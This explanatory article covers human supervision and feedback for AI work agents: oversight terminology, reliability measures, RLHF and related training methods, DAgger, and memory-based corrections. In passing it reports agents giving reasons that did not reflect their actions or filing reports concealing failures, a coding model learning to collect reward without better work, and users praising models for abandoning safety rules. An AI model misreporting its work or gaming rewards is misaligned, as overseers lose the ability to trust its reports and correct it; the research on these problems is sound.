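# Human supervision and feedback for AI assistants at work

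## What do supervision, feedback and teamwork mean here?

An AI assistant is a computer system that does work for a person, such as answering customers, writing code or summarising a patient's notes. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. An assistant that can also act through tools (files, email, a company's databases) is called an agent. An agent's mistakes are harder to undo, since recovering a wrong refund is harder than rewording a bad draft. Human supervision means that a person monitors, approves, stops or overrides the system while it works. Feedback means any human response the system can learn from.

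Policymakers, developers and the firms that deploy agents have converged on supervision as the standard response to the risk of such mistakes, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can notice anomalies, interpret the output and override it. This supervision is commonly called "human in the loop", but people often mean different things by the phrase.

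### Three origins of one phrase

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, the debate about autonomous weapons, and machine learning. On an automated flight deck, the computer does much of the flying while the pilot watches, ready to prevent harm if it makes a mistake. Engineers call this kind of job supervisory control, and it also exists outside aviation. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan apply the term to military operators in a report on networked warfare, and list information overload and deciding how much to automate among its difficulties.

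In the weapons debate, a machine may find and track a target, but a person must authorise it to fire. In machine learning, people supply data, and their judgements may have no immediate consequences. They label pictures or score a model's answers, and a training program adjusts the model to fit those judgements.

When an office worker who oversees an agent clicks "approve" on a proposed change to a customer's record, she is guarding against an accident, permitting an act that has consequences and quite possibly producing a training example. These jobs have different requirements. To guard against accidents, she has to be alert to things nobody anticipated. To give permission, she has to know what the action will do and have the authority to allow it. A training example only has to be informative, and it is almost as useful if it arrives a week late.

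Industry usage is even looser. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found technology companies using "human in the loop" for a person who only instructs an assistant, one who takes over at sensitive moments, or one who reviews the finished work. In a 2025 demonstration, OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, made dinner reservations and bought concert tickets but had the user take over to enter passwords and payment details.

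The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If she is in the loop, a refund waits until she approves it. If she is on the loop, the system issues the refund by itself while she watches, and she can step in. If she is out of the loop, nobody checks the refund beforehand or watches it go out, and the assistant is in unsupervised deployment. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" in a psychological sense, for an operator who has become a passive onlooker and lost track of the situation. A reviewer with a formal veto can still be out of the loop in that sense, because long stretches of monitoring wear down skill and attention.

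Supervision also differs in who makes the decision. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) takes up a proposal to say "AI in the loop" when a person decides and the machine advises, and to reserve "human in the loop" for systems that drive the decisions and call on people selectively. A doctor reading a suggested diagnosis is an example of AI in the loop, where the danger is that she relies on bad advice. A manager who hears from a purchasing agent only about unusual orders is a human in the loop, and the agent may do something wrong in a case it never raised with him.

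### Stopping this error and preventing the next one

Take a support desk where an assistant handles refund requests. The shop does not refund sale items, and the assistant keeps proposing to.

Supervision can happen without feedback. Suppose a reviewer checks every refund an AI assistant proposes and rejects the wrong ones, but the software deletes each rejection after blocking the payment. The shop loses no money, and the assistant keeps making the same mistakes because the rejections never reach it.

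Feedback can happen without supervision. Suppose refunds go out unchecked, and once a week a manager reads some closed cases. He notices that the assistant has been refunding sale items, so he writes an instruction, "sale items: no refund, offer an exchange", in a file of notes that the assistant searches before it answers. If the assistant finds and follows the note, it will handle next week's sale items correctly, but the money refunded last week is still lost.

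Whether a click on "reject" counts as feedback thus depends on what the software does with it afterwards, not on what the reviewer intended. A bare rejection also gives the system little to learn from, because it doesn't show whether the item, the amount or the customer's identity was wrong. A correction does, because it shows or states what should have been done. Supervision takes a person's time on every case, whereas a correction takes it once and can improve the handling of every later case of the same kind, provided the system retains it and applies it to the right cases.

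In machine learning, "supervised" and "unsupervised" describe how a system is trained, not whether a person oversees its work. Supervised learning means training on examples labelled with the right answer, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and unsupervised learning means finding patterns in data without such labels. For example, a spam filter built with supervised learning usually runs without human supervision, while a reviewer may approve every action of a language model that learned mostly from unlabelled text.

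### What a team member does besides being right

An assistant can be accurate and still be bad to work with. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) examines what people do for one another when they coordinate, and what a machine would have to do to take part. It starts from a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement that the parties will work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and signal if they intend to drop out. The parties must also be predictable to each other and open to direction from each other, and they must have common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions.

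Predictability lets the other party plan. A support manager who knows that the assistant handles address changes well but struggles with partial refunds can focus her attention on the refunds. But Klein and colleagues noted that machines that adapt to their users can become less predictable and can leave operators reluctant to adapt in turn. This is a problem for any plan to improve assistants through corrections, because each correction that changes how the assistant behaves also makes the reviewer's understanding of it slightly out of date.

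Accepting direction means people can change what the system does as priorities change. Klein and colleagues favour doing this through explicit policies, which limit the system's behaviour and can be changed while it runs, without rewriting its code. For example, a shop could require approval for refunds above £50 during the week of a suspected fraud, then lift the rule.

Even people have to work continually to maintain common ground. At an Army exercise that the same researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still called one of his staff because he could not tell whether the man had seen it. An assistant that has read the refund policy but hasn't been told about the product recall everyone discussed that morning has the same kind of gap, and it may not be obvious to anyone.

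Signalling trouble is perhaps the hardest of these demands. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can silently compensate for the uneven lift. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues observe that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. An AI assistant faces a less dramatic version of the same problem whenever it has to hand a doubtful case to a person.

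In 2004 they judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with one another. Language models have removed part of the obstacle, because anyone can now direct an assistant in ordinary words and ask it what it is doing, but its answers are not always trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect why they had acted, or filed reports that concealed failures.

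Some people object to calling these systems teammates. An assistant bears no responsibility for an expensive mistake, whereas a human colleague may lose a bonus or a job over one, so the word "teammate" may wrongly suggest shared blame. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a commentary in *Fortune*, keep the word but accept that people remain accountable for the outcome whatever role the agent plays. They also report a finding by Emma Wiles of Boston University that people caught 18% fewer errors when told that the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. They give only the headline figure, and conclude that companies should take the label more seriously, with clearer standards and ownership. The finding could as easily be a reason to drop the label. Either way, the requirements that Klein and colleagues set out still apply, because one can test whether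 a system is predictable, directable and quick to signal trouble without deciding what to call it.

### Reliability as repeated success

One part of predictability is easy to measure, namely whether the assistant succeeds again when the same task comes back. An average success rate doesn't show this. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced a measure that does, called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out a successful attempt, but it suits customer service less well, because an agent gets only one attempt at changing a customer's flight.

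For one task on which the assistant succeeds with probability p, and with attempts that do not influence each other, the formulas are

pass^k = p^k  and  pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When an assistant succeeds on 90% of single attempts (p = 0.9) and tries a task eight times (k = 8), its chance of succeeding every time (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%, while its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) is practically 100%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of single attempts.

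This arithmetic has to be done for each task separately and the results then averaged. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that raising a benchmark's average to the power k generally gives a different figure from pass^k. For example, an assistant that succeeds nine times in ten on each of ten tasks has an average of 90% and a pass^8 of 43%. An assistant that always succeeds on nine of the tasks and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%. The arithmetic also assumes that attempts are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real attempts often are not.

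In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A program checked whether each attempt had changed the right records and no others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, a model with openly available weights, succeeded on 57.37% of attempts but completed only 17.60% of the tasks all 20 times. The two models were about 9 percentage points apart in average success, but about 30 points apart in the share of tasks they completed every time.

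Had every task been equally hard for Opus 5, a success rate of 66.5% would have produced 20 straight successes about 0.03% of the time. Its failures must therefore cluster. It gets nearly half the tasks right every time, and on the rest it succeeds on only about 36% of attempts. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks. For anyone planning supervision this may matter more than the averages, because a reviewer who knows where the failures cluster can concentrate there, whereas scattered failures oblige her to watch nearly everything. (These are synthetic records and simulated customers, so the figures may not carry over to a real help desk.)

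Pass^k measures only part of reliability. It gives every failure the same weight, so a missing apology can count as much as a payment to the wrong person. Milletarì and Kundu cite a broader scheme that covers robustness, predictability and safety as well as consistency.

### The claim and its three premises

A popular plan for bringing assistants into a workplace combines supervision with feedback and promises growing independence as the reward. Ferrazzi and Smith describe one version, in which a manager treats the agent like an intern: she inspects its work closely, corrects the mistakes and gradually expands its duties. Cheng and Cheng would build the same progression into software. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, they suggest, that may indicate that the system can safely take such decisions alone, while frequent overrides may signal a need for tighter constraints or a better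 model. Stated as an argument, the plan has three premises:

1. People catch the assistant's errors.
2. Their corrections improve the system.
3. People can therefore safely widen the assistant's freedom, meaning the range of things it may do without asking.

An approval log can understate an assistant's error rate because reviewers miss some mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 10 refunds in every 100 wrong and its reviewer catches 4 of them. The log then contains 96 approvals, and a manager who counts approvals as successes will put the error rate at 4%. Now suppose the corrections work perfectly, so the 4 kinds of mistake the reviewer caught never recur. The assistant has improved. The reviewer now approves all 100 refunds, which looks like the best possible case for letting the assistant issue them alone, even though 6 are still wrong.

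## How do corrections change the model itself?

A language model is a very large formula that takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The billions of numbers inside the formula, its parameters, determine those probabilities, so changing the model itself means changing those numbers. A manager who writes "sale items: no refund" in a file of notes does not change the parameters.

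Most assistants run on a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed after release, so a reviewer who rejects a refund on Monday works with the same model on Tuesday. Jain notes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that most providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements and release a new model every few months. The reviewer's rejection can change the model only if the provider uses it in one of those training runs.

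### From a click to a changed parameter

Suppose the shop does train on its reviewers' responses. Getting from the click to the parameters takes five steps:

1. The software records the situation (the customer's message, the order, the refund policy), the action the assistant proposed, and the reviewer's response.
2. A program converts the response into something it can optimise. If the reviewer typed the right reply, that text becomes a target to imitate. If she only clicked a button, the click becomes a number called a reward, for example +1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject".
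3. For every parameter, the training program calculates how a tiny change would alter the probability of the target text or the recorded action. The full list of these slopes is called the gradient.
4. The program nudges all the parameters at once. A target text becomes more probable. A recorded action becomes more probable if its reward was positive and less probable if it was negative.
5. After many such nudges, engineers test the new version against the old one and release it if it holds up.

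Training on target texts is called supervised fine-tuning, and training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which Jain describes, the nudge for action a in situation s is proportional to

R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to the action, and ∇ stands for the gradient.

The training program makes "offer an exchange" more probable in one recorded situation, without writing down a rule about sale items. Because the same parameters produce every other answer, the change also affects situations the model represents similarly. Those might involve all sale items, only sale jackets, or some full-price items as well.

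### How much each response tells the model

Suppose the assistant can take any of 20 actions on a case, and exactly one is right. A rejection rules out one action and leaves 19. If the reviewer demonstrates the right action instead, the assistant learns at once what can take up to 19 rejections to learn. An acceptance also identifies the right action, but the assistant had already found it.

| Response | Refund example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
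|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | She clicks "reject" on a £40 refund | Whether this action was acceptable | What was wrong and what to do instead |
| Comparison | She prefers reply A to reply B | Which of the two is better | Whether either is good enough |
| Edit | She changes £40 to £25 and leaves the rest | Where the error was and what belongs there | Whether she checked the parts she left alone |
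| Demonstration | She handles the case herself | One complete right action | Which other actions would also have been fine |

An edit also provides a comparison without extra work from the reviewer, since she presumably prefers her version to the one she changed. A written remark such as "wrong amount" gives the model more information than a bare rejection but usually less than an edit. The usual training methods would reduce the remark to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a way to train on the words themselves. The model learns to produce the kind of answer that would receive a given remark. Developers then ask it for answers that would receive praise, and use new remarks on those answers in the next round of training.

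The more informative signals take longer to give. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on a demonstration, whereas a click takes a second and a popular product collects millions of them, so developers have put most of their ingenuity into using the quicker signals.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons a standard training signal for chatbots. Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced its modern form in 2017 with simulated robots and video games, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to make language models better at following instructions. Reinforcement learning needs rewards for far more answers than people have time to judge, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and score the rest.

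To build one, labellers see two answers to the same request and pick the better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the method assumes that the scores relate to people's choices by

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted chance that people prefer a depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if a scores one point higher, and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all pairs, where a is the one they preferred. A pair adds 0.31 to this sum if the model scores a one point higher than b, and 1.31 if it scores a one point lower.

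The formula also merges everyone's opinions. If 70 out of 100 labellers prefer a, the fitted gap is about 0.85 points, whether every labeller was slightly unsure or a firm minority of 30 had a good reason to disagree. If a support team's fraud specialist and customer-care lead judge refunds differently, averaging their preferences would lose the reason they disagree.

The assistant then trains on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For an answer y to a request x, it tries to maximise

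r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was originally loses 0.23 points. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from answers much like those the original model writes. Far from that territory its scores are guesses, and a model that pursues them hard enough will find answers that score well without being good.

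Newer methods simplify this process or change who judges the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For a model trained to the optimum under the penalty above, the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π₀), plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. Developers can substitute this into the preference formula and train the assistant directly on the pairs. As Kongsilp notes in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a method called KTO needs only a yes or no for each answer. It therefore more closely matches the approve and reject buttons in office software. In other variants, another AI model compares the answers.

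When a task has a checkable result, no one has to express a preference. The assistant makes many attempts, a checker keeps the successful ones, and training makes those more likely. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for digital work, describes checks by programs, people and other models. For a coding agent, the check may just be running the project's tests.

Developers can also combine rewards with written corrections. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this for its coding model Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in *The Batch*. When the model called a tool incorrectly during training, the developers inserted text suggesting better tools, then used the correct output to teach the model. They also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. A good deal of the feedback that shapes a current work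 agent therefore comes from tests and prepared hints rather than from people reviewing its work.

### Correcting an agent's steps

An agent works in a series of steps, and each action affects the situation it faces next. It therefore matters which situations people correct it in, as well as how they correct it.

The obvious way to train an agent is to record an expert doing the job and have the agent imitate her. But experts rarely make mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. Suppose a refund agent opens the wrong customer's record. If no recording shows an expert noticing this mistake and backing out, the agent may carry out the remaining steps correctly but on the wrong account.

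Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert first does the task, and a program trains a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to imitate the recordings. That policy then does the task itself and makes its own mistakes. The expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken. The program adds these labels to the earlier recordings and trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developers keep the version that does best on a separate test. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) reduces the expert's job to saying whether she agrees with the action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

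The mathematical argument for DAgger is about how mistakes add up. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy departs from the expert with average probability ε per step. If T = 50 and ε = 0.02, the policy departs from the expert about once per task (εT = 1).

- For plain imitation, ε describes performance only in situations the expert reaches. One slip can take the policy outside them, where nothing limits its errors, and all 50 steps may be lost. One slip at a cost of up to 50 steps gives a bound of εT² = 50 mistakes.
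- For interactive correction, ε describes performance in situations the policy itself reaches. If a slip costs at most u steps before the work could be back on course, the bound is uεT. With u = 1 that is one mistake.

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. A limit of 50 mistakes in 50 steps guarantees nothing about plain imitation, because the policy could in principle get every step wrong. Ross and colleagues also quote a formula for one unfavourable case, in which each prediction takes the previous one as its input. With the same numbers, it gives about 15 mistakes.

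The lower ceiling depends on demanding assumptions. Slips have to be recoverable. If the agent has sent money to a fraudster and no later step can get it back, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The expert has to be available, and right, in every situation the policy gets into. Some policy of the kind being trained must also be able to match her labels across the whole collection, or ε won't be small. The proof requires a "no-regret" learner, whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this property from strong convexity, a mathematical condition that the training of large neural networks does not generally satisfy. The number of rounds must also grow with the length of the task, and a small constant is added to the bound. For language-model agents, DAgger therefore supports a way of collecting corrections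 better than it supports a particular error rate.

In one experiment, a person demonstrated steering in a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that only imitated these demonstrations did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not include recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters recognized correctly, because a mistake there affects only one small part of the program's next input and so errors compound less.

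DAgger allows the expert to take over some steps while the learner collects data, but the guarantee holds only if the expert's share of control shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This is a problem for workplaces where a person approves every action. If the reviewer replaces each wrong step before it takes effect, the assistant never reaches the situations its own mistakes would have created. The reviewer's labels are correct, but they cover much the same situations as recordings of an expert at work. An assistant trained on them could look almost faultless under review and still have only the weaker guarantee when it works alone. One solution is to let the assistant work in a simulated copy of the help desk, where the consequences of its mistakes can unfold and no customer loses money.

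Even good corrections do not guarantee a better agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava hazards and supplied the right action wherever they disagreed with it. After each of five rounds, the system chose a new policy from a ready-made set according to how well it agreed with the corrections so far. In the group where the system adopted every update automatically, the agent improved in 74% of comparisons on the board people had corrected, but in only 65% when the researchers averaged its score over 18 boards. These percentages are specific to this design, and retraining the agent might work better than choosing from a small set of policies.

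In the other groups, people saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people chose the better policy only 42% of the time if the demonstration used the board they had just corrected, but 73% of the time if it used a board picked to show the difference between the policies. A reviewer who checks a correction by repeating the same case is using the less informative of these two tests.

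### Training on users of a live product

Cursor trains its live models on what its users do, not on situations labeled by experts. It has published more detail about this than most companies have.

Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Because wrong suggestions are distracting, the model should stay silent when it has little chance of being right. One solution is a separate filter that estimates the chance of acceptance and blocks weak suggestions. Jain describes how Cursor instead built the threshold into the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

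0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance thus earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Showing a suggestion has a positive average reward only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold c, with a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection, because the average is then p − c. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

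The nudging formula works only on actions from the current version of the model. Clicks collected before an update are responses to the old version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to collect data for the next. For Tab in 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

The company reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. The model got better at choosing when not to make a suggestion, but these figures don't by themselves show that it got better at writing code.

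Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which edits code as an agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the parameters, runs tests to catch regressions, and releases the new version if it passes. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

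The company published these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, and the gains are small. If 80 of every 100 edits survived before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82. A gain of that size may still be worth having at Cursor's scale, particularly if later cycles add to it. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and it takes large batches to see progress. (Composer also learned ways to collect reward without doing better work, which the developers had to block.) A help desk that reviews 200 refunds a day doesn't have billions of tokens to average out the noise, so its clicks are unlikely to improve a model the way Cursor's do.

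### How noisy ordinary feedback is

Cursor has a fairly concrete signal because a programmer either keeps an edit or removes it, but many assistants have only the user's next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) marked every user message that contained feedback on the previous answer in 109 real chatbot conversations. Later in conversations, more than half of the user messages contained feedback. Most feedback was negative. Some users corrected the mistake, while others only said that something was wrong, rephrased their request or asked for clarification.

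Automatically identifying messages that contained feedback was hard. Even with an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of them, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. The requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In one of the two collections, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, so training on all praise would reward the model for giving in to them.

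Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make good training material. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints to address each user's objection, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Training on rewrites from that same collection of conversations raised Vicuna-7B's score on a set of short questions from 6.09 to 6.68. Its score on longer and harder requests fell from 26.0 to 24.5, whereas training on fresh GPT-4o-mini answers to randomly chosen requests raised it to 28.9. One possible explanation the researchers give is that the harder requests were already precise, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows precise instructions less closely.

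Results are somewhat better when the training method lets the model infer what a complaint refers to. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's next message to reassess the model's reply. Suppose a user asks for only a YES or NO on whether water is wet, and complains when the model replies "YES, water is wet". The training program shows the model the request together with the complaint and recalculates how probable each token of the first reply would have been. The superfluous words become less probable, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so the model barely changes either. The method requires no reward model or labeller.

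Training on 14,000 real conversations, about 50,000 exchanges in all, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark that compares its answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on one that tests whether it follows exact instructions. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of the original. With the same number of unfiltered conversations, the two scores rose only to 50.7% and 84.5%, and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on the first benchmark but lost 1.2 on the hard questions.

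Adapting to one user's style was much faster. After the model had 50 exchanges with a user who wanted short, casual answers, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Both the user and the judge were AI models, and real people may be less consistent. Still, one person's steady preference is plausibly easier to learn than the mixed reactions of thousands of strangers. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell a helpful correction from an attempt at manipulation.

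All these experiments covered fairly short periods of training. Kongsilp studied what happens when a model keeps learning from users' reactions, using very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and simulated users. Each day a model worked through 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate program judged successful from the user's reaction. In an online shop where the simulated shoppers knew whether they had got the right product, a few polite messages could do lasting damage to the model. One shopper whose request had failed wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the program classified this as approval. Of 20 such runs with three versions of the judging program, seven trained on a failed attempt during the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores near zero. With an improved version that did not count politeness as approval,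 four of five runs stayed close to the ideal for two weeks, but by day 60 they too had lost most of their gains.

In a customer-service test, customers could not see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had made wrongly or not at all. The judging program interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The same limit applies to any reviewer who sees only the assistant's account of what it did. Her approval shows that the account was convincing, which is useful for training only if she could also check the record.

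Even when Kongsilp replaced the customers' reactions with the true outcomes, the larger model's overall score still fell from 23% to 13%. The model practised on airline bookings and shop orders. It succeeded more often on the airline bookings, which made up about three quarters of its successful attempts. This training raised its airline score from 28% to 35%, but its score on telephone problems, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Three runs with small tests are not enough to establish an effect, but this kind of spillover is to be expected when every skill shares the same parameters.

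## How can an assistant remember corrections without retraining?

Few organisations can change a model's parameters after every correction. A firm that rents its model from a provider usually cannot access them, and a firm that runs its own needs hardware and staff to train and test each new version. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) add in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that training a separate model for each of millions of users would be very expensive and could undo the safety behaviour that testers had confirmed before release.

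The alternative is to leave the model frozen and write the lesson down in an external memory, a store of notes that the assistant searches while it works. A note can take effect on the next case, and a person can read it, change it or delete it. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, a proposal from their company Pheo, combine the two approaches. Corrections go into a memory at once, where they are easy to reverse, and the company trains the model on them only when enough have accumulated. (Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge, and did not try out the training stage.)

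### From a correction to a stored rule

Suppose a reviewer rejects a refund for a sale jacket and types "sale items: exchange only". A typical memory system then does the following:

1. It records the episode, including the customer's message, the assistant's actions and the reviewer's remark.
2. A language model distils the episode into a rule, such as "When a customer returns a sale item, offer an exchange and do not issue a refund." The rule leaves out the customer's name and order number.
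3. The system stores the rule, often with a question that a future assistant might ask in the same situation.
4. When a similar case arrives, the system retrieves the closest rules and adds them to the text the model reads.
5. When new feedback arrives, the system revises the rule, deletes it or leaves it alone.

Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Each list defines a direction in space, and the program compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and near 0 when the texts have little in common. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses this measure when storing a new note. If the similarity to the closest existing note is above a threshold, a language model merges the two.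 Otherwise, the program adds the new note as a separate entry.

### Learning from edits

Gao and colleagues developed an early version of this idea for writing assistants. People often fix a draft they dislike, so their edits provide feedback without extra work, but the edits don't include the reasons for them. In the researchers' general framework, PRELUDE, the assistant infers a description of the preference behind the edits and uses it in later drafts. Their algorithm, CIPHER, prompts a language model after each substantial edit to describe a preference that would explain it, then stores the description with an embedding of the source document. For a new document, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents and merges them into one instruction.

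In a test of CIPHER, GPT-4 simulated a user who wanted different things for different kinds of documents. For instance, the user wanted Wikipedia pages turned into bullet points and news articles turned into stories for children. The assistant was never told which kind of document it had. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. On summaries, the preference it inferred was closer to the correct one than to any of the other four about half the time.

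A simpler method distilled one general preference from all the past edits. Its summaries needed about 20% more editing than those from an assistant that learned nothing. The edits were fine, but the assistant no longer had a record of which documents they came from.

### What a correction adds to a verdict

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, compared corrections with verdicts alone on the same work. They used the banking part of τ-bench, where an attempt succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the right state. The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents. In each condition, the agent made four passes through the same 97 tasks.

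The control agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between conversations. A second agent received only a verdict of success or failure after each conversation. After a success, it stored the decisive action as a rule. After a failure, it could store only a warning against what it had just done, because the verdict did not include the right action. A third agent also received, after each failure, the list of actions that would have solved the task, which it stored as a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN these actions". The researchers did not test the second agent on Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger of their two models, because of the cost.

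| Model and feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Solved among tasks the control never solved | Success again after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, none | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | – | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 5 of 84 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 22 of 84 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, none | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | – | 70% |
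| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 28 of 57 | 83% |

With Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the control's, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections beat verdicts by 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 11.1. The gain appeared only once the memory contained something. All three agents did about equally badly in the first round. The corrected agent then improved from 9 successes to 23 by the fourth round, while the control stayed flat.

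Corrections helped mostly on tasks the agent could not do by itself, while verdicts mostly helped it repeat what it could already sometimes do. On the 84 tasks that the control never solved, corrections led to 22 solutions and verdicts to 5.

Verdicts look better in the last column, which shows how often an agent that has just succeeded on a task succeeds on it again. This may be because the verdict agent's rules came from procedures it had already carried out successfully, while many of the corrected agent's rules described work it had never managed. An agent with no memory also repeats many of its successes, because some tasks are easy for it. With Mistral Large, the corrected agent repeated its successes 65% of the time and the control 61%, so corrections taught it more tasks without clearly making it more consistent. With Claude Sonnet 5 the difference was larger, 83% against 70%.

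The three Mistral Large agents tied at 3.1% on pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts. An agent that fails a task, receives a correction and then gets it right three times in a row still scores zero on this measure.

Storing a verified solution often didn't help. In the fourth round, after every earlier failure had added a correct answer to the memory, Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 49. But the tasks are hard, and in tests by the benchmark's designers, the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time even with the critical documents in the prompt.

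### Do the lessons carry over to new tasks?

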